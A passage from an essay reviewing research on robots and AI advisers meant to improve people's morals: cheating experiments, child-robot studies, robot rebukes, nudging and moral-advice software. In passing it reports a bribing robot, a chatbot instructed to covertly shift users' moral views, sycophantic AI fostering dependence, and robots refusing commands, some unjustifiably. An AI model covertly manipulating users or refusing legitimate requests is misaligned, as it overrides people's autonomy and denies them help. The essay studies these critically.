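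The setting may explain why the robot head in Pittsburgh seemed to do better. Its participants had signed consent forms and were about to report their earnings to a researcher, so they had good reason to think somebody was behind the robot. People walking past a tray of cookies had much less reason to think so.

In a classroom experiment, 56 students took a test in 14 groups of four, with a Nao robot, a human or nobody invigilating. Hardly anyone cheated openly in any of the groups, so the experiment could not show whether the robot prevented cheating. But the students talked significantly more when the robot was invigilating, which suggests that they did not see it as much of an authority.

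Esteves, Petisca and Paiva (2018), in *Cheating in the Presence of a Robot*, had 160 people play a dice game online, half of them with a moving picture of a robot watching. Participants in both groups cheated, but honesty-humility, a personality measure, predicted cheating only in the group with the robot. Perhaps a watching robot mainly restrains people who already care about honesty. However, a significant relationship in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ.

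A partner can also encourage cheating by joining in. *Studying the Opposing Effects of Robot Presence on Human Corruption* (Roizman, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes a game designed to separate this effect from the effect of being watched. Two players each roll a die in private and report the number, and they earn money only if the numbers match. Honest players should match in about one round in six. For the first 20 rounds the partner reports ordinary numbers, and after that only fives and sixes, which suggests that the partner is cheating. The team predicted that a human partner's suspicious reports would lead people to cheat but a robot's would not, so a robot would offer the benefits of supervision without the risk of collusion.

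The design is clever, but the paper presents only the plan and comments from eight pilot runs, so the "opposing effects" in its title are still a hypothesis about robots. Some of the student volunteers said, perhaps jokingly, that cheating felt like a fair way to recover some of their tuition fees.

### A game about recycling

In the editorial for their special issue, Cappuccio and colleagues call an experiment on recycling "decisive empirical evidence" that robots can encourage ethical behaviour in public settings. They write that the children who took part acquired environmentally friendly habits as a result.

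The experiment used a game called PeppeRecycle, in which a child competes against Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. They take turns, three each, to decide which coloured bin a real piece of rubbish belongs in. Pepper guesses using an image-recognition program, and a human judge says whether each answer is right. Pepper encourages a child who gets one wrong, and adds facts such as how long a plastic bottle takes to decompose.

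The participants were 51 children aged seven to nine from three primary schools in Bari, Italy. All of them played against Pepper. No comparison group had a lesson from a teacher or played the same game with a friend, so the results can't show whether any improvement came from the robot, the game or the judge who corrected the answers.

After the game, the children matched three kinds of material to three bin colours. They were right 84% of the time for plastic and metal, 90% for glass and 84% for paper. But the developers reported no score on the same task from before the game, and many of the children had probably learned the colours at home. A child who knew two of the colours could also work out the third.

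The developers did compare some of the children's own ratings from before and after they played with the robot. The children reported more enjoyment, more new information and more confidence in their ability to recycle. These results are encouraging, although children excited by a robot may want to please the adults who brought it. The developers also report an average of 0.59 for anger on a scale that they say ran from 1 to 4, so they must have described or coded the scale wrongly.

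Nobody checked what the children did with their rubbish the following week, and the developers proposed longer studies to find out whether the good behaviour would last. The experiment is evidence that children enjoy learning about recycling from Pepper and feel more capable afterwards, which is at most a change in attitude. "Decisive" is the wrong word, because the experiment gives no evidence of a habit, and a child who knows that the bottle goes in the yellow bin may still drop it in the nearest one.

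A later experiment, *Engaging children with social robot-led Nutritional Education* (Perla, De Carolis and Massaro, 2025), compared lessons on healthy eating from Pepper with lessons from a human teacher. Children found Pepper more engaging, but knowledge increased in both groups. Without the comparison group, the team might have credited Pepper with knowledge gains that a teacher could also have produced. Perla and colleagues call for longer programmes, which would also show whether Pepper stays engaging once the novelty wears off.

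### Robots that react to rough treatment

Other designers have tried to teach children not to hit robots. Making the robot seem hurt may not be enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes interviews with children who had abused a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Of these children, 74% described the robot as human-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. The researchers had usable interviews from only 23 children, but the results count against the assumption that children hit robots because they think robots can't suffer. Many hit the robot because they enjoyed it or were curious to see how it would react.

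Shelly, a robot tortoise from South Korea, takes away some of that enjoyment. Its shell lights up and its head and limbs wiggle while children stroke it. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, it pulls its head and limbs into its shell and stops playing. *Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) reports that hiding reduced abuse while keeping the children engaged, provided it lasted the right length of time.

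According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, children abused the robotic tortoise Shelly less when it responded by hiding for 14 seconds than when it did not hide. When it hid for only seven seconds, abuse increased, because the children treated the hiding as a reward. When it hid for 28 seconds, they got bored and left. The researchers had warned the children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it, so the children did not have to work out the connection themselves.

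These results suggest that the children were responding to the interruption rather than to Shelly's display of fear. If they had felt sorry for the robot, seven seconds of hiding should not have encouraged them to hit it again. Even children who didn't care about the tortoise would learn to stop hitting it, because hitting it ended the game. Interrupting play is useful for protecting robots, and parents use similar methods with toddlers, but the children's response is evidence of compliance rather than kindness.

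The children may have learned more from each other than from the robot. When a child hit Shelly and made it hide, the child often faced complaints from others who wanted to keep playing. Some children who had met Shelly at earlier tests also told newcomers that they should pet it and not hit it. This suggests that they remembered the rule after the robot had gone, although only for the same robot in the same place. Jason Choi, one of the developers, told IEEE Spectrum that he believed the children had also learned not to abuse other robots, but the team had not tested this. Whether they became gentler with animals or with each other is also an open question.

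In *Where is Your Nose?* (2013), Costa, Lehmann and colleagues describe seven sessions of about ten minutes in which eight autistic boys aged six to ten played with Kaspar, the humanoid that tells children when a touch hurts. Most of each session was about naming body parts, but Kaspar's sensors also distinguished gentle touches from rough ones.

Neither gentle nor rough touches changed significantly between the first session and the last. More than 90% of the touches were gentle, which left little room for improvement, and with eight boys the study could detect only a large effect. It also had no comparison group who played with Kaspar without the feedback about touch.

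*Using a Humanoid Robot to Elicit Body Awareness and Appropriate Physical Interaction* (Costa, Lehmann and colleagues, 2015) later reported that children touched Kaspar gently more often as the sessions went on. This may not be the improvement that the earlier paper failed to find, because a child who gets used to a robot may simply touch it more, and if most of his touches were gentle to begin with, most of the extra ones will be too. Showing that the feedback works would require the proportion of rough touches to fall further than it does with a silent Kaspar.

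The 2013 study contains more promising evidence about how the boys related to people. The time they spent looking at the experimenter rose from 4% in the first session to 16% in the last, while the time they spent looking at Kaspar fell from 75% to 51%. Boredom may explain part of this, because they also spent more time looking elsewhere. But one teacher said she had stopped a lesson to let two of the boys keep talking to each other, because she had not seen one of them interact with anyone before. This is only an anecdote, and Kaspar may not have been the cause. Still, how a boy behaves with another child when the robot is not teaching him is closer to the aim of Virtuous Robotics than how often he pats the robot.

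### A robot that offers a bribe

If robots can improve people's conduct, they can presumably also make it worse. *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2016) tested one way this might happen. Sandoval later helped to develop Virtuous Robotics. In the experiment, 60 people played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a Nao robot for 50 cents a win. For half of the players, the robot sometimes changed its gesture after seeing theirs so that they would win, which increased their winnings by about 20 to 25%.

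The robot then asked the player, as a favour, to describe pictures from a stack of 150 icons, a task the team had deliberately made boring. Nearly everyone agreed to help, but those who had received the bribe described 5.5 icons on average, compared with 10.1 for the others. The gap was widest when the robot had said during the game that it would need help later. In that case, players described about 4 icons if the robot had lost on purpose and 13 if it had played fairly.

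So the bribe seems to have backfired, perhaps because it looked like a fault and made people less willing to spend time on the robot. But describing icons harms nobody, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would do something wrong in return for a robot's favours. A test of that would need a robot that asked the player to, say, hide a mistake from the experimenter.

Sandoval and colleagues also report that people liked the bribing robot more, with an average rating of 4.41 compared with 4.21. The spread of the scores implies a standard error of about 0.18 for the difference, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The players' comments are more informative. About a third of those who had received the bribe mentioned the robot's behaviour in a questionnaire, but none of them criticised it morally. Some were confused, and a couple thought the robot was being kind. People may therefore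 fail to recognise misconduct in a robot that they would recognise in a person, which is a risk for any machine meant to set a good example.

### A trial that could tell the outcomes apart

A better trial could use the class that marks its own spelling tests. The pupils would type their answers on tablets that kept a copy, so that researchers could compare the real scores with the reported ones. This would require some secrecy, so parents would have to agree to it beforehand, and the researchers would have to explain it to the pupils afterwards and never expose an individual child.

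The researchers would randomly assign whole classes to one of four groups. In one, a robot would lead exercises about honest marking for a term. In another, a teacher would lead the same exercises. A third group would have a silent robot in the room, and a fourth would have ordinary lessons. The silent robot is meant to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being taught. In *Cheating with robots*, Petisca, Esteves and Paiva similarly compared people playing a dice game alone, with a silent robot watching, and with a robot that spoke. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues studied risk-taking by people who were alone, with a silent robot, or with a robot that encouraged them to take risks.

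The school would take the robots away on randomly chosen days during the term. If the inflated scores came back on those days, that would mean the robots had mainly produced compliance. Questionnaires before and after the term would measure changes in attitude, and the researchers would check whether the pupils whose answers changed also cheated less.

The robots would then leave for good, and the classes would continue to mark their own tests for the rest of the school year. If honesty had become a habit, the pupils should still mark honestly, even when they were in a hurry. The evidence would be stronger if the children who had worked with the robot stayed more honest than those who had done the same exercises with a teacher.

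Virtue would be the hardest to detect, because a bright pupil can give excellent reasons for honesty without caring about it. The researchers would need to look for it in situations that the exercises had not covered. For example, a shopkeeper working with the researchers might give a pupil too much change, or a pupil might be able to escape blame by letting a classmate take it. Other situations would require judgement, as when a pupil must decide whether to tell a nervous friend that her singing is poor just before she goes on stage. Interviewers who did not know which group the pupil had been in would then ask why she had acted as she did. No single answer would prove much, but honest behaviour across different cases, for reasons that fitted each one, would be good evidence that her character had changed.

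The trial would have to be much larger than the one by Hoffman and colleagues, which had 20 people in each group. Suppose that 30% of pupils normally inflate their scores and that the robot reduces this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 290 pupils in each group if every pupil behaved independently. But classmates copy each other, as some of the snack-takers did. With 25 pupils to a class and a modest correlation of 0.1 between classmates, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, to nearly 1,000 pupils (about 40 classes) in each group.

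Keeping robots in schools for a term is at least practical. Staff and volunteers at a specialist nursery for autistic children used Kaspar in their daily work without researchers on site, and the children took part for more than 16 months on average. Dropping the silent robots and the ordinary lessons would cut the cost of the trial by about half. The trial would then compare the robot only with a teacher, which probably matters most to a school deciding whether to buy a robot.

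## Robots that object, rebuke and advise

Suppose the woman's daughter, tired of arguing about the midday tablet, tells the robot to crush it into her mother's yoghurt and say nothing. A robot designed to support moral learning ought to object, and might even get the daughter to think about what she is asking for. But it can do neither unless it recognises that secretly medicating a competent adult is wrong. A robot that corrects or advises people therefore needs some of the moral judgement that the imitation approach is meant to copy.

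### What a robot needs in order to object

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz call the necessary abilities moral competence. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they asked what makes people morally competent and how a robot could have the same capacities, and they listed four components. They listed five in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* because they separated moral vocabulary from norms.

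Malle and Scheutz think a judgement, decision or remark is moral only because it relies on norms, so norms come first. The robot with the yoghurt needs a norm against giving competent adults medicine without their knowledge, and it has to activate that norm when somebody mentions yoghurt. Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) that nobody had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Language models have since learned many norms from text, but applying the right one in a kitchen is still harder than stating it.

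Moral vocabulary consists of the concepts and words for representing and discussing norms, such as "wrong", "consent" and "blame". Moral judgement applies the norms to a case. The robot has to be able to recognise, for example, that there is nothing to object to if the mother hates the taste of the tablet and has asked for it in her yoghurt. Moral decision and action mean choosing conduct that fits the norms, such as leaving the tablet uncrushed if she has not consented. Moral communication covers explaining, objecting and blaming.

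A robot that only refuses could stand still and would not need the last of these, but a robot that rebukes needs all five because a rebuke is itself an action that can be right or wrong. For example, it might be fair to tell the daughter that she is deceiving her mother but unkind to do so in front of the neighbours.

The robot also needs norms for how people should behave. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) points out that a robot's moral statements may rest on the norms for robots or on those for the person it is talking to, which can differ. For instance, people might want a care robot never to tell a white lie but forgive a daughter who pretends to like a birthday cardigan, so a robot that judged her by its own norms would be too strict.

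### A question that sounds like agreement

If there are two yoghurts in the fridge and the robot asks whether the daughter means the strawberry or the lemon, she could reasonably conclude that it sees nothing wrong with the plan. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, of the Colorado School of Mines, noticed that robots could give this impression even if they would never carry out the order, because their software asked about an ambiguous command as soon as it detected the ambiguity, before running any moral check.

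Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect on 58 people recruited online. Everyone watched a video of a humanoid Pepper robot in a laboratory and rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers. They also rated how permissible they thought the robot believed this would be. Half then saw a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer" and Pepper ask whether to inspect the one on the left or the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "knock over" in place of "inspect". Everyone then answered both questions again.

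At the start, participants thought knocking over a computer was wrong, giving it an average rating of about 2 out of 7. After the second video, ratings rose more in the "knock over" group, by about one standard deviation (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6). The data were about 310 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. The result for what participants thought the robot believed was almost the same, and agreed with earlier experiments in which people only read similar dialogues.

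But the person in the video said different things to the two groups. Hearing someone calmly ask the robot to knock over a computer might suggest that the computer is broken, whatever the robot replies. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and add that encountering the idea twice might have made it seem less shocking. Agreement with the earlier experiments doesn't remove the problem, because the dialogues were so similar.

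Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, largely fixed that problem. Their 80 participants all saw an office worker who was alone with Pepper ask it to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asked whether the worker meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said that it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the refusal thought it less permissible for the robot to comply than those who heard the question. The Bayes factor was 18.7, meaning the data were 18.7 times as likely if the refusal had this effect as if it had none. Since the worker's words were identical in both videos, the difference must come from the robot's reply. However, nobody rated the theft beforehand, so the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it.

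The two experiments are decent evidence that what a robot says can change what people say about a norm a minute later, but neither tested whether people would act differently. It is also unclear whether people changed their minds about the norm or only about the particular case. Jackson and Williams wonder whether people inferred that the computers were unimportant, or that the robot's makers had a good reason for letting it knock things over. Similarly, if the robot's question about flavours led the daughter to assume that the doctor had approved the yoghurt, she would be wrong about this case, but her opinion of deceiving patients might not have changed.

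To avoid this, the robot can check each possible meaning of a command before it speaks. It makes a temporary copy of its model of the world, simulates acting on each meaning there, and rules out any that would require something forbidden or impossible. If several meanings remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it states its assumption and acts. For example, if someone told it to fetch "the vase" and it was not allowed to touch the fragile one, it would say it assumes the person means the plastic one. If no meaning remains, it explains why.

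In the yoghurt example, both meanings would fail if somebody had put secret medication on the forbidden list. The method makes the robot consult its norms in time but does not supply them. A robot built on a language model may not have the original fault, but it could still imply approval by moving on to the practical details.

### Reasons and tone

A robot can also mislead people by the reason it gives for refusing. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, imagine that Alice tells a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his laptop password. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would have helped. The commands in their experiment varied in wrongness and difficulty, from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at her. Based on the replies people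 preferred, they conclude that a robot should consistently give the moral reason, and that whether it should also mention its physical limits depends on the situation.

*Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation* (2022) also warns that a robot which explains the morality of a command but ignores politeness may be less effective and less well liked. It is hard to know which kind of politeness suits a robot. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 people videos in which a person waits until a teammate has left the room and then asks their robot to do something improper, from tampering with the teammate's pay to playing a harmless prank. Participants preferred direct, formal replies and found hints and chummy appeals to being on the same team uncanny or irritating. An earlier experiment with 31 students had suggested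 similar preferences.

Onlookers rated whether a reply was likely to be effective. Riley was fictional, so the ratings don't show whether a reply would make someone in Riley's position reconsider.

### The Confucian case for a rebuke

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* that a robot should sometimes blame a person who makes an unethical request, rather than only refuse. They think the robot should do this even if it is impolite, because a rebuke can help the person develop morally.

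Zhu and colleagues draw on early Confucian ethics, which they interpret as an ethics of roles. On this reading, what someone ought to do depends on their roles, such as being a parent, friend or teacher to particular people. Part of a friend's role is to remonstrate, which means telling you when you are going wrong, so a friend who only pleases you is failing in that role. Since some care robots may have long and close relationships with people, Zhu and colleagues think such robots should remonstrate with them too.

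They expect a rebuke to work in two ways. It can develop reciprocity (*shu*), the virtue of not doing to others what you would not want done to you. The daughter might ask herself how she would feel about finding a tablet in her own lunch. A rebuke can also develop what the philosopher Mencius called the heart of shame, an inborn tendency that can grow into righteousness. On this account her hot face is part of the learning, because moral understanding involves the body and the emotions as well as reasoning. Someone with a good character uses blame to improve, and eventually she should catch herself before the robot speaks. The proposal aims for self-criticism to replace the robot's criticism in the long run, so that the robot is no longer needed.

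It also limits when the robot should speak. The robot should rebuke the daughter while she is still only asking, since criticism does less good once the tablet is in the yoghurt. It should blame her only if it expects this to make her reflect, and to predict that it needs some model of her state of mind. If she has slept three hours and already feels ashamed, she probably needs the robot to ring the district nurse rather than blame her.

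There is some evidence that a robot's objections can influence people. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's refusals and displays of distress led people to abandon a questionable task, and another in which a robot's jokey reproach made a team more aware that someone had been rude. But a person who stops once has only complied with the robot, and no one has yet found that repeated rebukes build character. Displays of distress are also a dubious method because they work by suggesting that the robot is suffering.

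The proposal assumes that people will treat the robot as a social and moral agent. Zhu and colleagues have good evidence that people often do, although they apply somewhat different norms to robots. But people can treat a robot as an agent without giving it the standing of a friend. We accept criticism from a friend partly because she has made mistakes of her own, risks something by speaking, and would accept the same from us, and none of this is true of the robot.

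Two reviewers of the paper pointed out that in Confucian thought, the difference in power between father and son makes it inappropriate, or at least ineffective, for a son to rebuke his father. Zhu and colleagues answer that robots will seldom have the role of a son. But the medicine robot comes fairly close, because it does for an old woman what her daughter used to do.

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, welcomes the shift of attention from an individual moral agent's qualifications to relationships in *Shifting Perspectives* (Gunkel, 2020). Shame is more contentious. Elder (2023) observes in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that much English-language philosophy and psychology regards shame as mostly destructive, whereas Confucian philosophy associates it with moral growth. The daughter might reconsider, or she might send the robot to its charger and crush the tablet herself.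 Elder thinks experiments with robots could help settle how shame works, because they remove many of the complications of dealing with another person. Such experiments would be useful, but the Confucian account of shame relies on the complications they remove.

### Advice against cheating

A robot could also speak before anybody has done or asked for anything wrong. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, tested this in a game where people could cheat without getting caught. They analysed responses from 199 Americans, recruited through Mechanical Turk, who watched videos of a Nao robot explaining the rules. Each person rolled a virtual die on a separate website and reported the first result. The bonus rose in steps of 20 cents, from 10 cents for a one to 90 cents for a five, but a six paid nothing. The robot told everyone that they were sharing 90 cents with the next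 participant, so cheating would leave that person with less.

One group heard nothing further. The other three each heard one more sentence, based on a different ethical theory.

| Advice | Gist of the sentence | Claimed a five | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 of 51 (35%) | 5 of 51 (10%) |
| Deontological | Cheating for a bigger bonus is morally wrong | 20 of 53 (38%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |
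| Virtue-based | Cheating for a bigger bonus will make you a cheater | 23 of 48 (48%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Role-based (Confucian) | A good member of this community wouldn't cheat at others' expense | 20 of 47 (43%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |

If everybody had been honest, each number would have made up about 17% of the reports, or around 33 sixes. Only 12 people reported a six, so nearly two-thirds of those who rolled one probably claimed something better.

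None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that the deontological advice worked better than the other two. But people who heard it claimed slightly more fives than those who heard no advice, so it's hard to see it as a success.

The groups were so small that even a sentence that made everyone honest would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of producing a significant difference from the control group. Pooling the three kinds of advice gives a clearer answer. Of the 148 people who heard any of them, 63 (43%) claimed a five, 7 percentage points more than in the control group (95% interval from about 8 points fewer to 23 more). So a sentence like these, from a robot on video, is unlikely to prevent much cheating.

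The experiment is still a poor test of Virtuous Robotics. Telling people that one lie will make them cheaters appeals to their self-image but doesn't give them the practice that habituation requires. The control group had also heard why cheating was unfair to the next person, so the experiment measured only the effect of one additional sentence.

*Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared the robot with a human adviser. The role-based advice reduced cheating when a human gave it, but none of the robot's advice did. One would expect this if an adviser's standing in the community matters, because an appeal to what good members of a community do makes more sense from somebody who could be a member.

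Two other studies are a little more encouraging. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) had students earn lottery tickets in a laboratory, and a robot then told them about a charity event for students at their university. Role-based advice led students to donate more tickets than deontological advice did. This result compares two kinds of advice, so it doesn't establish that either is better than no advice. Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, found signs that role-based language works better after reflection exercises, and that a chance to practise afterwards may help people grow into their roles. Reflection and practice are much closer to what Cappuccio and colleagues have in mind than a warning before a game is.

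Robots that run on language models can now argue their case at length. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), people followed a robot's suggestion to reallocate resources in 22 of 36 attempts (61%), but the researchers found no sign that their attitudes had changed. This is a small sample, but Tossell and colleagues (2025) cite research in which people obeyed robots in positions of authority about as much as they obeyed humans. People may do what a robot tells them without accepting its moral advice.

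### Who may try to improve an adult

Suppose that robots become good at this. There would still be the matter of whether they should do it to adults who haven't asked.

A robot's objection to a request is easier to justify than an attempt to improve the character of the person making it. When the robot refuses to hide the tablet, it protects the mother, and it doesn't need the daughter's consent for that. But the daughter is only visiting her mother's house and never agreed to be coached. Zhu and colleagues say that our moral obligations are strongest towards those closest to us, and that a robot should likewise be less concerned with strangers than with its own teammates. On that view, the robot could tell the daughter plainly why it won't help, without trying to improve her character.

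*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot that refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic, and proposes that whoever gives a command should be able to override the robot's objection. This works reasonably well for the beer, where the harm falls mainly on the person giving the order, but it would also let the daughter insist on the yoghurt. The person whose body or interests are at stake should have the power to override, and the robot has to work out who that is.

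An owner who has rightly overridden several of a robot's objections will probably override the next one without listening. In the simulations in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70%. A simple rule about risk reduced this to 26%, with about 11 refusals per episode, of which about one (9%) was unjustified. A robot that learned by trial and error reduced it to 0.5%, but it refused about 19 times per episode, and about four of those refusals (22%) were unjustified.

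In *Robotic Nudges* (2015), Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech discuss whether companion robots may go beyond objecting and nudge their users towards being more ethical. A nudge steers a choice without removing any of the options. The paper uses Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate what a robot might encourage. According to Georgia Tech, their later article, *Nudging for Good*, concentrates on whether a companion robot could nurture empathy and get its user to perform charitable acts.

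People usually defend nudges by arguing that they help us do what is good for us, as a reminder to take medicine does. A nudge towards charity mainly benefits strangers, so its defenders have to argue either that the strangers' need justifies it or that generosity makes the giver's own life better. Both arguments have some force. A modest gift can matter a great deal to someone who has lost a home in a flood, and many people wish they gave more. Advertisers and charities already work on our feelings, so a robot's owner would still be influenced if the robot stayed silent.

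But a companion robot, unlike a leaflet, might detect when its owner is lonely, and she may give because she doesn't want to disappoint it. Someone also has to choose the cause, and few people would want the manufacturer to choose it. The robot could avoid most of these problems by reminding her that she had meant to give something this year, showing her several appeals and then changing the subject.

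Calboli (2022) examines whether robots' nudges are transparent. Many writers on nudging think transparency protects people's autonomy. One objection to transparency is that a nudge may stop working once people know about it, but that seems a reason to give up the nudge. Concealment can be effective, as in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), where researchers instructed a chatbot to push users' moral ratings in a particular direction without telling them.

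Correcting people's manners can be more insulting, even though it seems a smaller matter. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) reports on 21 focus groups from the ACCOMPANY project. The 123 participants, who included older people, relatives and professional carers, discussed what to do when values such as autonomy, safety and social connection conflict. Draper and Sorell want older people to keep as much autonomy as younger adults have.

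That aim suggests a test for Nina's robot, which stops cooperating when she is rude. The test is whether we would accept the same treatment of a younger, independent adult. Hardly anyone would install a machine that withheld a rude 40-year-old man's tea until he said please. If it would be outrageous to treat him this way, Nina's age doesn't make it acceptable to do it to her. Her dependence probably makes it worse, since he can make his own tea.

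The best reply is that the people Nina is rude to are entitled to civil treatment, whether or not she wants to improve. Her daughter can't easily walk away, and a paid carer may be afraid to complain. But that doesn't mean a robot should enforce this by withholding tea. It could tell Nina once, in private, that the carer had seemed upset, which would give her a reason to apologise and leave the decision to her. Repeating the message would be riskier. According to *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), prolonged negative feedback may make people feel guilty, patronised or demoralised, and researchers should look for these effects as well as for compliance.

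The case would be different if Nina had asked for blunt correction, as people do when they hire a personal trainer, perhaps because she had noticed that her daughter was visiting less often. She would still need to be able to call it off. If she did so every time the robot criticised her, the arrangement would achieve nothing, but if the robot refused to stop in the middle of a quarrel, it would be bullying her. The robot could stop as soon as she told it to and ask her the next morning whether she wanted to resume.

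## Language models as moral advisers and tutors

Nina could get blunt correction from a chatbot on her phone instead of a robot. She could describe the quarrel with her daughter and ask whether she had been unfair. Many people already seek similar advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

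Philosophers designed software for moral advice before chatbots could discuss moral questions. Their two main designs differ on whether the software should tell the user what to do or only help her work it out.

### An adviser that applies the user's values

People often fall short of their own moral standards. Someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin to put a paper cup in. Someone committed to equality may let racist intuitions affect how they judge people, and someone who opposes violence may become aggressive when their blood sugar is low. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software to help with all these failures.

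The moral adviser would work much like an app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby, except that some of the criteria would be moral. The user might ask for a restaurant that serves no factory-farmed meat or pays its staff properly. If she couldn't state her values, the software would ask what she thought was right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. It would then gather the facts, recommend the option that best fitted her values, and perhaps rank the others. It could also store her partner's values and remind her of them when she booked a table for two.

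The model for this adviser is the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth imagined a being who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, has no personal stake or passions, is always consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. On his theory, a moral statement is about how such an observer would react. Giubilini and Savulescu drop the idea that the observer's verdict holds for everybody. Their adviser tells users only what they ought to do given their own principles.

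As an invented example, suppose the woman with the midday tablet tells her daughter that she stopped taking it two weeks ago, and asks her not to tell the doctor. The daughter has told her adviser that she puts her mother's safety first and her mother's independence second. The adviser looks up the drug and finds that stopping it suddenly can be dangerous, and that the next appointment is three months away. It recommends ringing the doctor today. Its second choice is to give her mother until Friday to ring the doctor herself, and its third is to keep the secret. If the daughter had put independence first, the order might have been different.

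She may hate this advice. Giubilini and Savulescu think her dislike would be useful, because she would have to ask whether the ranking or her reaction was wrong. Perhaps her mother's trust matters more to her than she had said, or perhaps she is only afraid of an argument. This is Rawls's reflective equilibrium again, with the software supplying the awkward cases. In their example, a utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away half her income might settle for a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian.

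An adviser that applied any values its user chose would also serve a psychopath. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that a panel of experts install basic filters, so that the software never recommends killing or stealing, for example. They accept that the filters would occasionally make its advice wrong, as when someone has to steal to save a starving person. Within these limits, users could choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts set up for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply.

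Unlike Misselhorn's avatar, the adviser leaves the action to the user, but it handles most of the reasoning. The daughter supplies a ranking at the start and makes a telephone call at the end, and she need not understand how the ranking led to the call. If the software stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before she had it, or worse if the worry about moral deskilling is right.

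### An assistant that asks questions

The philosopher Francisco Lara, among others, proposes a different design, the Socratic assistant. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human instruction only if it increased their capacity to reflect and decide for themselves. The Socratic assistant therefore starts without a list of values. The user gives an initial answer, the software tests her reasoning, and she makes the final decision.

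Suppose the daughter first says she should tell the doctor because her mother can't make this kind of decision any more. The assistant asks why she thinks so. Her only evidence is that her mother stopped the tablets, and the assistant points out that disagreeing with a doctor doesn't show that someone is incapable of deciding. It explains that doctors usually use that description for someone who, roughly, can't understand and weigh the relevant information, and it tells her what is known about stopping the drug. Then it asks whether her husband should report her to her own doctor if she skipped her tablets. She says no, so she has to find a difference between the two cases.

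The assistant can also tell her if few people share her view, which may be a reason to think again. If her watch shows that she has slept only four hours, it might suggest leaving the decision until the morning. If she then decides to talk to her mother first, it can help her plan how to bring the subject up.

A Socratic dialogue takes much longer than getting a recommendation, and it is unnecessary for someone who knows what she values and only needs to know which bin a paper cup goes in. The daughter, however, had misunderstood what she was deciding. An adviser that accepted her description of her mother could have given her excellent reasons for making the wrong choice.

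The Socratic design is less neutral than it looks, though, because somebody has to choose which questions the software asks and when it mentions that a view is unusual. Ten questions about the dangers of stopping the drug would lead the daughter to the doctor almost as surely as a recommendation would, and questions are harder to object to. People who get better at reasoning can also use the skill to make excuses. The design's supporters admit that it doesn't directly motivate people, but they hope that good arguments, or a vivid picture of how an action would affect others, will sometimes change what someone wants to do.

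*AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) assesses such proposals by whether they produce tangible moral change, whether they infringe on autonomy, and whether they hinder the development of people's natural moral skills. These criteria can conflict. The adviser may get its user to put every cup in the right bin without teaching her why it matters. The Socratic assistant should be better for her moral skills, but it may not change which bin she uses.

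According to an interview in Nautilus, no company had yet developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some had contacted Lara about it. The lack of a commercial version matters less now, because anyone can prompt an ordinary language model to question them Socratically. It is harder to ensure that the model keeps questioning users who would rather have it agree with them.

### A companion that explains what people have done

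Both designs help people before they make a decision, whereas the software Yorick Wilks proposes in *A moral companion* would help them understand their actions afterwards. Wilks starts from the philosopher John Gray's view that people mostly act without calculating consequences or consulting rules. If Gray is right, people may understand their own reasons no better than engineers understand the workings of a neural network.

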